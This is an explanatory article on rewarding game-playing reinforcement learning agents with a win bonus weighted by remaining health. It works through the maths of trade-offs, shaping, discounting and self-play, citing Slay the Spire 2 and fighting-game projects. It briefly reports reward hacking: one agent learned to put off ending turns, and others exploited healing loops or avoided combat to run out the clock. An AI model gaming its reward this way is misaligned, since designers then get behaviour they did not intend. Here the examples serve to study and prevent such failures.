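# Rewarding a win by the health left: how health-weighted end bonuses steer learning agents

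## What a health-weighted end reward is and why designers use it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The designer writes a formula, the reward function, that scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that its scores go up. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, describes this as specifying what the agent should want "rather than prescribing exactly how it should behave".

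In combat games and simulations, the obvious choice is to reward the agent for winning. Many designers also add a health-weighted bonus, which makes the reward for a win larger the more health the agent has left at the end. The bonus takes about one line of code, and designers add it for several reasons, some of which fit their game better than others.

### One fight as a learning problem

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game with a 2026 sequel, Slay the Spire 2. On each turn of a fight, the player draws five cards and spends three points of energy on playing some of them. Attack cards take health (hit points, or HP) off an enemy, and other cards block incoming damage. When the player ends the turn, the enemies act. The fight ends when one side has no health left.

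The agent is the program that plays. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In practice, the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the fight as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. An episode is one complete run of the task. In one personal project on the game Slay the Spire 2, an episode is roughly one fight. *Slay the Spire 2* (2026), the project author's page explaining the game, counts each card play and each end of turn as one step.

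After every step the agent receives a number, the reward, which is often zero. The learning algorithm tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over the episode:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The project sets it to 0.99, according to its author's technical tour, *Reinforcement Learning, Grounded In One Project* (2026). A win worth 1 that arrives 25 steps from now counts for 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. Its agent is the strongest reported for the sequel as of November 2026, and wins 62–77% of full runs at the highest difficulty without any search.

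In each round of learning, the agent plays a batch of fights with its current policy (16 fights in the personal project). At each step, a second output of the network, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come. The algorithm then makes an action more probable in similar situations if the reward that followed exceeded the prediction, and less probable if it fell short. Both the project and Chen and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that does this while limiting how much each update changes the policy. Whether a reward encourages an action therefore depends on the prediction. If the value function predicts 1.5 and the fight returns 1, the algorithm makes the agent's actions less probable, even though the agent won.

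A reward that arrives only at the end, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is sparse. A dense reward arrives at many steps, for instance as a small penalty each time the agent takes damage. Reward shaping means adding reward terms to speed up learning or guide behaviour. One kind, potential-based shaping, adds reward when some score of the agent's situation rises and subtracts it when the score falls, in a way that keeps the best policy the same. Hand-designed terms without this guarantee can change which policy is best, which is partly why Chen and colleagues removed early shaping terms for health, relics and upgrades from their agent's training. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, use a potential-based term on health but do not claim that their whole objective has the same optimum as the win rate.

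Health left at the end is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of something harder to measure, such as the agent's chances in the next fight. Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. For example, the agent in the personal project learned from an early reward to put off ending its turns.

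### The bonus and its near relatives

In its simplest form the health-weighted bonus is part of a terminal reward, one that the agent receives once, when the episode ends:

- win: 1 + c × (health left / maximum health)
- loss: −1

The health weight c sets how much a full health bar adds to a win. With c = 1 and a maximum of 70 HP, a win with 60 HP left earns 1.86 and a win with 10 HP left earns 1.14. With c = 0, both earn 1. A loss earns −1 whether the enemy was nearly dead or untouched. Choosing c takes more care than choosing a tie-breaker because it also affects how much chance of winning the agent will give up for health.

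A per-step health reward instead adds or subtracts reward during the fight, each time health changes. For an agent that starts at full health, never heals and does not discount, the penalties add up to the total health lost, so they rank wins in the same order as the bonus does. Unlike the bonus, the per-step penalty also applies in fights the agent goes on to lose. It arrives at the step where the damage happened, perhaps twenty steps before the bonus would.

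A reward for the change in health during a fight can act like a health-weighted end bonus. Chen and colleagues have their agent practise single fights, starting from positions that it reached in earlier runs. An ordinary practice fight earns +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus the change in health as a fraction of the maximum. If f₀ is the fraction at the start and f₁ is the fraction at the end, a win totals 1 + f₁ − f₀, and a loss, where f₁ is zero, totals −1 − f₀. Nothing the agent does in the fight alters f₀, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best for that starting position. Without that term, the reward is 1 + f₁ for a win and −1 for a loss, which is the health-weighted bonus with c = 1.

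The battle simulator in *TABX* (2026) rewards health and victory separately. At each step, its agents share a reward equal to the change in the gap between the two teams' average health fractions. At the end, they receive +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Health affects this end reward only if time runs out. In that case, the team with the higher average health fraction wins, and a tie counts as a loss for the learning team.

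### Three published formulas

The simplest example is Pitkin's *Mini-spire*, which uses the formula above with no extra terms. It is a fast reimplementation of Slay the Spire combat that so far contains one character and one enemy. By default the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. An optional term adds current health divided by maximum health, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient, to the reward for winning. A coefficient of 0.0 leaves only the outcome reward, and 1.0 adds the full health fraction to a win.

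The personal project on the sequel combines the bonus with two other terms. The code in *Reinforcement Learning, Grounded In One Project* has these parts:

- at the end: 1 + (health left / maximum health) for a win, −1 for a loss
- at each step: −2 × (health lost in that step / maximum health)
- at each end of turn: −0.01

Because health appears twice, a full health bar is worth 3 rather than the 1 that the terminal line suggests. For an agent that starts at full health and does not heal, with f the fraction left and n the number of turns, a win totals 1 + f − 2(1 − f) − 0.01n before discounting, which simplifies to 3f − 1 − 0.01n. In the author's worked examples, which match this formula, a win with no damage in 3 turns totals +1.97, and a win with 20 of 70 HP lost over 5 turns totals +1.09. A narrow win, with 60 of 70 HP lost over 8 turns, has a negative total of −0.65. The author lists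 a "clean loss" at −1.00, but a loss in which the agent bled slowly totals less because the per-step penalties add up first. An agent that falls from 70 to 20 HP before the fatal blow ends near −2.43, before turn penalties. The author chose the factor of 2 so that the penalty for bleeding out over a whole fight would be about as large as the terminal reward.

FightLadder, a research benchmark built on five fighting games including Street Fighter II, also mixes the two kinds of health reward. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, define the reward at each step as

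α × [ λ × (health the opponent lost) − (health the agent lost) + bonus ]

where α is a scaling factor and λ controls how aggressive the trained agent becomes. They set λ to 3 in three of the games and to 1 in the other two, for practical performance. At λ = 3, taking a point of health off the opponent earns three times what losing a point costs. The bonus comes only at the end of the game. It rises with the agent's own remaining health after a win, and after a loss it turns into a penalty that grows with the opponent's remaining health. Li and colleagues specify the direction of these relationships but not a formula or a weight. They say they chose the whole reward to agree with the win rate, so that the player who wins more often also collects more reward on average, though that need not hold for a player who wins narrowly and loses badly.

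Grading losses as well as wins is an older idea. In the StarCraft combat task of *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), the end reward adds three times the team's remaining health after a win and subtracts three times the surviving enemies' health after a loss.

### Health as a resource for the next fight

Pitkin gives the most concrete reason for the bonus. He writes that finishing a fight in Slay the Spire with more health is generally accepted to put the player in a better position for the fights that follow. The game's rules support this. Health, cards, relics, potions and gold all carry over from one encounter to the next, so card plays "can affect survival many floors later" (*DemoEvolve*, 2026). A run has about 40 fights, and a single loss ends it. Health also matters at rest sites, where the player must choose between recovering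 health and upgrading a card, because a player who arrives healthy can take the upgrade.

On this account, designers use the bonus because they want an agent that wins whole runs but train it on single fights, where it never experiences the consequences of finishing with little health. The bonus stands in for those consequences. An agent that trains on whole runs experiences them directly and should not need the bonus. The full-run reward in *AlphaDefect* does leave health out, and covers only floors climbed, bosses beaten and the final win. Health counts only in the practice fights. Even there, Chen and colleagues omit it when the agent practises the last two bosses in sequence, after which the run is over and leftover health has no use. They do not explain the omission, but it follows from the carry-over argument.

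The argument gives a reason to reward remaining health, but much less guidance on how large the reward should be. An accurate weight would match how much each extra point of health raises the chance of winning the run, and there is no reason to expect that increase to be the same at 10 HP as at 60. Neither Pitkin's weight nor the one in the personal project is derived from results in later fights. Hand-set weights can also be far off. When Chen and colleagues checked their early shaping terms against replayed boss fights, the terms had overvalued upgrades and relics by factors of two to six.

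The argument that leftover health helps in the next fight does not apply to every game. In Street Fighter II, both fighters begin each round with full health, so a winner's leftover health gives no advantage in the next round. Mini-spire has only one fight so far, and Pitkin describes the health term as preparation for the full game.

### A clear win as evidence of good play

*Reinforcement Learning, Grounded In One Project*, an account of a personal project, gives a different reason. It says that making the terminal bonus proportional to remaining health is the way to get a policy that prefers "surviving cleanly over surviving barely". Health matters here as a sign of the quality of the win, whether or not another fight follows.

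The health left after a win carries some information about how often the same play would win if the fight were repeated. Chen and colleagues point out that the order of the cards largely decides a single fight in Slay the Spire 2, and a player can win a run after poor decisions or lose one after good ones. An agent that won with 3 HP left would probably have lost under a slightly worse shuffle, while one that won with 60 HP left had room for bad luck. Chen and colleagues used health this way outside the reward when they prepared starting positions from human players' runs. They made a subset of wins that ended with at least 33 HP, about half of the wins they had reviewed, as a stand-in for comfortable wins.

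The health left after a win doesn't always reflect skill. A strong player may deliberately sacrifice health to end a fight before a dangerous enemy grows stronger, and then receive a smaller bonus for that win.

### More information for the learner

A third reason, which designers tend to imply more than state, is that a graded result gives the learning algorithm more information than a bare win or loss. The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. Ubisoft, the game company, gives the example of a chess player who makes a mistake that loses the game five moves later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty arrives only when the game ends, and the algorithm has to trace it back to the mistake.

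A Slay the Spire 2 fight takes 20 to 30 actions, and credit for the result has to pass back over them through a value function that has learned nothing at the start of training. *Reward Shaping* (2026), from the same personal project, reports that the agent lost about 98% of its early fights and play stayed close to random under a plain win-or-loss reward. Li and colleagues report that their baseline algorithms also could not learn to play well from a sparse +1 or −1. For air combat, *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) says it adds tactical terms to an end reward of +1000 or −1000 because relying on the end reward alone often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable.

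These reports are good evidence that sparse rewards can fail, but weak evidence that a health-weighted bonus helps, because the designers all included rewards during the fight and none tested an end bonus alone. The bonus also doesn't shorten the delay before the agent is rewarded, since it arrives at the same moment as the win.

The health bonus distinguishes between wins, and how much that helps depends on how often the agent wins. In Pitkin's easy fight, a random policy already wins about 52% of the time, so each win-or-loss result carries close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no outcome can carry. His agent was winning about 90% of fights within roughly 50,000 training steps and had stopped losing by about 80,000. At a 2% win rate, each result carries about 0.14 bits, and the bonus helps little because 98 fights in 100 still return the same −1.

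The bonus is most informative late in training, once the agent wins every fight. A plain win-or-loss reward then returns +1 each time, the value function learns to predict +1, and the algorithm has nothing left to correct. With the bonus, the agent keeps learning, but from then on it learns to save health. For c = 1, a win that keeps 60 of 70 HP returns 1.86 and one that keeps 10 returns 1.14. If the value function predicts 1.5, the first result makes the agent's actions more probable and the second makes them less probable.

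A designer who wants the reward to help earlier has to grade losses as well. FightLadder does this by basing its end penalty on the opponent's remaining health. Chen and colleagues do it in practice fights against bosses, where a losing agent still receives a reward equal to half the fraction of enemy health it removed. Designers can also use health to train an agent without adding to its reward. Besides using a shaping term, Chen and Xie train their network to predict, as a side task, the fraction of health left at the end of each fight. To do this, the network has to learn what reduces health.

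## How the bonus changes what the agent maximises

With a plain win-or-loss reward, the agent maximises only its chance of winning. A health-weighted bonus also rewards the health left after a win, so the agent will accept a lower chance of winning if its wins leave it with enough extra health. The health weight c determines how much chance of winning it will give up for a given gain in health.

### The exchange rate between wins and health

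Suppose a policy wins a fraction p of its fights and has, on average, a fraction h of its health left after the fights it wins. Leaving discounting aside for now, a win pays 1 + ch on average and a loss pays −1, so the expected reward is

p(1 + ch) − (1 − p) = p(2 + ch) − 1

When the health bonus has weight c = 0, the expected reward is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, so the policy that wins most often also earns the most. With a larger c, a policy that wins less often can earn more if it has more health left when it wins.

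An agent might have two plans for the same fight. Plan A attacks hard, wins 90% of the time and has 30% of its health left when it wins. Plan B blocks more and has 90% left when it wins, but the slower fight gives the enemy time to grow stronger, so B wins less often. With no bonus, the agent prefers A whenever B wins less than 90% of the time. At c = 1, plan A is worth 0.9 × 2.3 − 1 = 1.07, and plan B is worth 2.9p − 1, where p is B's win rate. The agent therefore prefers B as long as p is above about 0.71, although at that rate B loses almost one more fight in five than A does.

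The full reward in the Slay the Spire 2 project, where a full health bar is worth 3, gives health more weight. Ignoring healing and the small turn cost, a win from full health totals 3f − 1, where f is the fraction left. A loss totals −3 if the agent is penalised for losing the whole health bar. The expected reward is then p(2 + 3h) − 3, which ranks policies exactly as a bonus with c = 3 would. Plan B now scores higher as long as its win rate is above about 56%.

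That figure depends on how the code handles the killing blow. In the training loop printed in *Reinforcement Learning, Grounded In One Project*, the last step of a fight gives the terminal reward instead of the damage penalty, so the fatal hit adds no damage penalty. If losses typically total −2.43, as in the earlier example of an agent that falls to 20 HP first, B's break-even win rate drops to about 51%. If a single blow kills the agent from full health, the loss totals only −1. The expected reward is then 3ph − 1, and the agent prefers B as long as B's win rate is above 30%.

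The turn penalty is small enough to leave out. One HP out of 70 adds 3/70, or about 0.043, to the reward, and each turn subtracts 0.01, so the agent still gains if it takes four extra turns to save one HP.

Only the ratio of c to the gap between the rewards for a bare win and a loss matters. In the simple formula the gap is 2, which equals the bonus for two full health bars at c = 1 and for two-thirds of a bar at c = 3. A designer who copies a health weight from another project therefore has to copy the win and loss rewards too. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the gap is 1, and a weight of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 2 above, so B is preferable down to about 62%. Partial credit for losing also narrows the gap.

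The agent never gains by deliberately losing a fight it is certain to win, because every win gives a higher reward than every loss. It accepts a lower chance of winning in return for more health only when it chooses between plans with uncertain outcomes. In a game with no randomness and a fixed opponent, each plan either wins or loses, and the bonus only ranks the winning plans by health left. In Slay the Spire, the shuffled deck makes the outcomes of most plans uncertain.

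### A floor under the win rate

However the fight works, the bonus can cost the agent only a limited share of its wins. Let p* be the highest win rate that any policy achieves, and let h* be that policy's average health after wins. Let p′ and h′ be the same quantities for the policy that earns the most under the bonus. Since that policy earns at least as much as any other,

p′(2 + ch′) ≥ p*(2 + ch*)

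Health fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the left side is at most p′(2 + c) and the right side is at least 2p*. Dividing by 2 + c gives

p′ ≥ p* × 2/(2 + c)

At c = 1, the best policy under the bonus wins at least two-thirds as often as the best possible.

| Health weight c | Win rate at which plan B matches plan A | Lowest possible share of the best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 95% |
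| 0.5 | 79% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 67% |
| 3 | 56% | 40% |

An agent reaches the floor only in the extreme case where the policy that wins most often always finishes with almost no health and some other policy always finishes unhurt. In most fights, policies differ less in the health they leave. If every policy worth considering leaves between 30% and 90% of health after wins, then by the same argument the floor at c = 1 is 2.3/2.9, or 79%.

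A designer can also use the bound to choose c. The agent gives up at most 5% of the achievable wins if c is no more than about 0.1, and at most 1% if c is no more than about 0.02. At weights that small, random variation in wins and losses may hide the health signal until the agent wins nearly every fight.

The bound applies to the best policy under the reward, but a learning algorithm may find a worse one. The bound also depends on a fixed gap between the rewards for a bare win and a loss. When the Slay the Spire 2 loop gives only −1 for a loss, both the gap and the bound disappear. Under 3ph − 1, a policy that wins every fight with 10% of its health left scores lower than one that wins 11% of its fights at full health.

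### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The guarantee behind potential-based shaping comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved it in 1999 in what researchers call the policy-invariance theorem. The designer gives every state s, meaning a full description of the situation, a score Φ(s) known as its potential. For each step from a state s to a next state s′, the designer then adds the reward

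F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

Klassen's lecture slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a short proof. Q(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state, s′. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. This gives the same equation for the game with F added, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, their ranking doesn't change. The identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

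A similar result appeared earlier in operations research, and lecture notes from 2025 credit it to Porteus in 1975. The notes are also titled *Reward Shaping* but are unrelated to the Slay the Spire 2 project.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse, that if a reward added to transitions has to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the game, it must have the potential-based form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. A term outside that form may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has no general guarantee of this.

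Fights end, and that calls for an extra condition. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of F is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the starting potential Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect, and the final potential Φ(s_N), which the agent influences through where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops.

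His counterexample has two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first yields 100 + 10γ and entering the second yields 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is. Setting all final potentials to zero is the safe choice. Any other shared constant would also work without discounting, but with discounting it would be worth more in short episodes than in long ones.

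Designers can easily miss this condition. In the university lecture slides *Reward Engineering*, Hahsler presents the formula and states that it does not change the optimal policy, but does not mention final states.

### The health bonus as shaping with a missing correction

Suppose a designer uses health as the potential, with Φ = cf, and does not set it to zero at the end of the fight. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to cf_N − cf₀, where f₀ and f_N are the health fractions at the start and the end. Since f_N is zero after a loss and the fraction of health left after a win, this total is the health-weighted bonus minus a constant that the agent cannot affect. The bonus is therefore potential-based shaping on health without Grześ's correction, and a narrow win and a clean win correspond to his two final states.

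A compliant version sets the potential to zero when the fight ends. On the last step the agent then receives −cf, where f is its health fraction just before that step. The totals for three fights, with c = 1 and no discounting, come out equal:

| Fight | Shaping during the fight | Shaping on the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win without damage | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Win with 60% left | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
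| Loss after falling to 20% | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

The agent loses reward when it takes damage, and the last step deducts reward for whatever health remains. The *Reward Shaping* lecture notes give this correction as a separate rule that subtracts the potential at the final stage.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't work, because the potential one step before the end then stays in the total, and it can differ between endings just as the final potential did. Grześ had once proposed this method himself, and he explains the fault in his 2017 paper.

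Because the compliant total is the same for every fight, the term cannot make the agent favour either of two plans that win equally often, even if one leaves more health. A designer who wants health for its own sake, or for a later fight, has to change the objective and accept some rate at which the agent trades chances of winning for health. A designer who only wants faster learning can use the compliant form. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several learning algorithms, such shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward, so it gives the learner a head start in its predictions without changing its goal.

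The size of the agent's head start depends on the potential. Klassen's slides repeat the 1999 paper's suggestion to use an approximation of the optimal value function, which is the most reward the agent can expect from each state. If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1 and there is no discounting, that value is twice the chance of winning, minus 1. The agent's own health is a crude estimate of this value, since an agent with 20% of its health left may be about to win or lose, depending on the enemy. A potential that also included the enemy's health would probably be better.

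A compliant potential can still mislead an agent early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross small grids in which a step into lava ended the episode. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at every final state. Halfway along the route, walking into lava earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, because the potential rose from about −0.5 to zero. The best step towards the goal earned only about +0.12. Walking into lava was never the best choice over a whole episode, but a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the deaths in early training. Agents nevertheless learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no shaping.

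The same problem can arise with health. If a designer writes the potential as minus the health lost, an agent that dies from 30% health receives an immediate +0.7c. If the potential is the health remaining, the agent loses 0.3c for the same death. Both potentials are compliant and differ only by a constant before the end state. But with the second, an agent that wins with 90% of its health receives 0.9c less on the winning step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's analysis implies that these differences cancel once the value function has learned to predict them, so they matter most early in training.

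### Step penalties and end payments

A designer can charge for damage as it happens instead of paying for health at the end. Let k be the penalty for losing a full health bar. If the agent never heals and there is no discounting, the penalties over a fight add up to

−k(f₀ − f_N) = kf_N − kf₀

A penalty of k for each point of health lost adds up to an end reward of k times the remaining health, minus a constant. If every fight continues until one side dies and the penalty counts the health lost to the killing blow, the agent has no health left after a loss, so the penalty has the same effect as a health-weighted win bonus with c = k.

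Healing breaks the equality if the penalty counts only losses. An agent that loses 30 HP, heals 30 and loses 30 again is penalised for 60 HP although it is down only 30. The step reward in the Slay the Spire 2 project is never positive, so it does not reward healing when it happens. A reward for every change in health, positive or negative, keeps the equality. The opposite mistake is to reward healing without penalising damage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that a bonus that rewards increases in a score and ignores decreases has a positive total around any loop in which the score varies. An agent with such a health reward could gain by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. In their navigation tasks, the agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this kind of bonus.

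Penalties and the bonus also differ when a fight can end with both sides alive. At a timeout, an agent under step penalties keeps the value of its remaining health, kf_N, whether or not it did anything useful, but an agent under a bonus paid only for wins gets nothing.

An agent might be able to hide until the clock runs out and finish unhurt, or follow plan A, which wins 90% of the time with 30% health left. At health weight k, plan A is worth 0.8 + 0.27k. If a timeout counts as 0, hiding is worth k and becomes the better choice once k is above about 1.1. If a timeout counts as a loss, hiding is worth k − 1 and the threshold rises to about 2.5. If the health bonus is given only for wins, hiding is never worth more than 0, while plan A is worth at least 0.8 at any health weight.

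In the battle simulator *TABX*, health decides the winner at the time limit. Its developers observe that a penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat, and they count ties as losses to discourage agents from surviving without fighting. A team that never fights therefore loses, but a team that has landed one good hit can still win by avoiding combat until time runs out.

Some per-step rewards give the agent a stronger reason to delay. If it is rewarded at every step for the health it still has, a longer fight yields more total reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts repeated bonuses, which can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, with one-time bonuses, which avoid this build-up but can still change which course of events the agent prefers. The health-weighted bonus is a one-time bonus. Even step penalties that cannot build up in this way may produce stalling,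 as the Slay the Spire 2 project found with an early version of its reward.

### Discounting

Discounting shrinks the reward for a win and its health bonus by the same factor, so the trade-off between winning and keeping health stays the same for fights of equal length. But it lowers the weight of both relative to damage taken now. In the Slay the Spire 2 project, the end reward keeps most of its value even at the first action of a fight. In FightLadder, Li and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.94, so a bonus 100 decisions away keeps about 0.2% of its value.

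In Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames per second, FightLadder's agent makes a decision every 8 frames. A reward loses half its value for every 11 decisions it is delayed, or about a second and a half. Early in a round, the end bonus therefore has almost no direct influence, and the agent mostly maximises its advantage in damage over the next few seconds. The bonus's health term matters mainly in the closing moments of the fight.

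The time between decisions matters as much as γ. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) kept FightLadder's γ of 0.94 and varied this interval from 4 to 60 frames. If the discount applies once per decision, as it normally does in PPO, a reward's discounted value halved over about 0.75 seconds at the shortest interval and 11 seconds at the longest. The agents won 74% of their evaluation games at 4 frames, 89% at 8 and 100% at both 16 and 60. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the success of long intervals to easier exploration and credit assignment, and to scripted opponents that fall for repeated attacks. The longer horizon may also have contributed, since it grew with the interval.

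Designers can avoid this side effect by setting the discount in seconds. Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Faynt* for agents that play Super Smash Bros. Melee, using a half-life of 4 seconds in their first training runs and 8 seconds in a later one. A reward 13 seconds away keeps roughly 10% of its value with the shorter half-life and 32% with the longer one. In the later run, the damage their agent received fell by more than two-thirds within about eleven hours, but they had also changed several other settings and do not attribute the drop to the half-life alone.

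Discounting also makes a win worth less the later it comes. At c = 1, a win with 30% health left earns a reward of 1.3 and a win with 90% left earns 1.9. With γ at 0.99, the healthier win is worth waiting for if it takes at most 37 more decisions. With γ at 0.94, the limit is 6. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a later loss too, so an agent that is going to lose has a reason to stall even when the reward contains no health term. With γ at 0.94, delaying the loss by 11 decisions roughly halves the penalty.

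Finally, discounting breaks the equality between step penalties and end payments. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the potential-based reward into a progress part and a part that accrues at every step. Applied to health, their split can be rearranged as

k(f′ − f) = k(γf′ − f) + k(1 − γ)f′

where f and f′ are the health fractions before and after a step. The left side is the ordinary reward for a change in health. The first term on the right is potential-based, and its sum depends only on where the fight starts and ends. The second is a small payment, at every step, for health the agent still has. At γ = 0.99, an unhurt agent receives 1% of k per step, and at 0.94 it receives 6%. In effect, the agent gains by taking damage later. Losing half its health on the first step costs 0.5k, while the same loss 25 steps later, at 0.99, costs 0.39k.

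### Linear and curved bonuses

The bonuses discussed so far are linear, meaning each point of health adds the same amount to a win, so only the average health after wins matters, not its spread. With a bonus based on the square of the health fraction, the spread also matters.

An agent might choose between a steady plan, which ends every win with 50% health, and a swingy plan, which ends half its wins with 10% health and the other half with 90%. Both average 50%. With c = 1, a linear bonus adds 0.5 to the average win under either plan, while a squared bonus adds 0.25 under the steady plan and 0.41 under the swingy one. An agent with the squared bonus would prefer the swingy plan even if it won only 85% of fights with that plan and 90% with the steady one.

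A convex bonus curve, which rises faster as health increases, makes the agent favour gambles with its health. Under the squared bonus, a point of health is worth nine times as much at 90% as at 10%, so the agent guards a nearly full bar closely and does little to protect its last few points beyond what survival requires. A concave curve such as the square root does the opposite. In the same example, it adds 0.71 for the steady plan and 0.63 for the swingy one. The swingy plan would have to win about 93% of its fights to match the steady plan's 90%.

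There is little direct evidence on curvature, and it comes from medicine. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (2017) uses a decision model that scores a patient's side effects and tumour progression at the end of treatment. It weights the two equally, tries exponents of 3/2, 2 and 3 in the score, and computes the optimal policy for each exponent to show how the shape of the final reward affects the choice of treatment. These policies are exact solutions of a small model, so they show how the curve changes the objective, but not how a learning agent would respond.

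### When both fighters learn

Slay the Spire's enemies follow fixed rules, so only the agent responds to the reward, but in a fighting game both sides may be learning. A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training has a clear target in such games because, as Li and colleagues note, each has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and the equilibrium policies are non-exploitable.

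When only the winner gets a health bonus, the two fighters' rewards add up to cf instead of zero, where c is the bonus weight and f is the fraction of health the winner has left. If an agent trains against a copy of itself and each wins half the fights, each gets an average reward of ch/2, where h is the average of f. At c = 1, that is 0.1 if winners finish with 20% of their health and 0.45 if they finish with 90%. Neither copy gains by surrendering, but both get more reward from short, one-sided fights than from close ones, even though neither wins more often.

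In FightLadder, the two fighters' per-step rewards add up to λ − 1 times all the damage in the fight, before scaling, where λ is the weight on damage dealt. The damage terms cancel at λ = 1, but at λ = 3, the setting for Street Fighter II, both fighters can gain reward by trading blows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their shaped reward can make the game general-sum, meaning that the two rewards no longer have to cancel. The winner's end bonus and the loser's penalty may cancel, since the penalty grows with the winner's remaining health, but only if both follow the same formula.

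The usual fix is to subtract each player's gains from the other's reward. In two-player mode, *DIAMBRA Arena* (2022), a platform for training agents on fighting games, gives the second player the negative of the first player's health-based reward. Janati and colleagues compute a score for each player and reward the difference. Taking one of the opponent's lives earns 1 and dealing one percentage point of damage earns 0.01, so 100 points of damage are worth as much as a life. For a health-weighted bonus, the fix is to give the loser −1 − cf, where f is again the winner's remaining health.

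Even so, health can still change which policies form an equilibrium. Grześ shows a related effect in a small cooperative game that ends after two moves. The original game has equilibria that pay 10 and 9, and both players avoid an ending that pays −10. Giving that bad ending a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium in which both players head for it. A student project on a wargame, *MiniHedgemony*, reports that agents improved steadily in self-play when rewards were symmetric, but that shaping terms that differed between the two sides destabilised or distorted training.

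A zero-sum health bonus can also give a higher average reward to the fighter that wins less often. Suppose one fighter wins 55% of the rounds, always with 10% of its health left, and loses the rest to an opponent that has 90% of its health left. If c = 1 and the loser's reward is the negative of the winner's, the fighter averages 0.55 × 1.1 − 0.45 × 1.9, or −0.25 per round. The opponent averages +0.25, although it wins only 45% of the rounds.

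## What the bonus reveals about the designer's intent

A designer may add a health term to the reward for winning for one of three reasons. The agent may need the health in later fights, the designer may count preserving health as part of good play, or the designer may care only about winning and use the term to help the agent learn. The code looks the same in each case, but the best reward and the behaviour that counts as a failure depend on the reason. For example, losing a few extra fights in order to finish the others in good health may be what a designer wants if the agent has to survive a long run, but not if the bonus was only there to speed up learning.

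### Three readings of one formula

If health is a resource, as in Pitkin's explanation of the bonus, it matters only because it helps the agent get through later fights. The right end reward is then the agent's chance of completing the remaining fights with the health it has left. Leftover health should count for nothing in the last fight of a run, and Chen and colleagues leave it out of the reward when their agent practises the final bosses.

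If health is part of good play, the bonus belongs in the reward permanently, even in a last fight. The weight c should then match the rate at which the designer would trade wins for health, and the designer should judge the finished agent by the same mixture. Similar rewards in air combat use other quantities. In *Calculated Moves*, a dissertation on training simulated fighter aircraft, Toubman (2020) grades victories from "barely winning" to "winning convincingly" by how quickly the agent wins and how few missiles it fires. Toubman also reproduces a scoring function by Yao and colleagues that gives a weight of 0.7 to the outcome, 0.2 to the share of time in which no radar or missile tracks the aircraft, and 0.1 to the share of missiles that hit. A completely safe flight is therefore worth two-sevenths of a win. Toubman objects that safety can be a misleading sign of success in a team, because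 one aircraft may expose itself so that the other can shoot.

If the bonus is only a learning aid, the designer's goal is a high win rate. The designer can use shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, or remove the bonus once the agent wins reliably. Keeping the bonus can also be reasonable. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) recount Singh and colleagues' observation that the best reward for a limited agent may differ from the designer's own measure of success. The best c is then the one whose trained agent wins most often.

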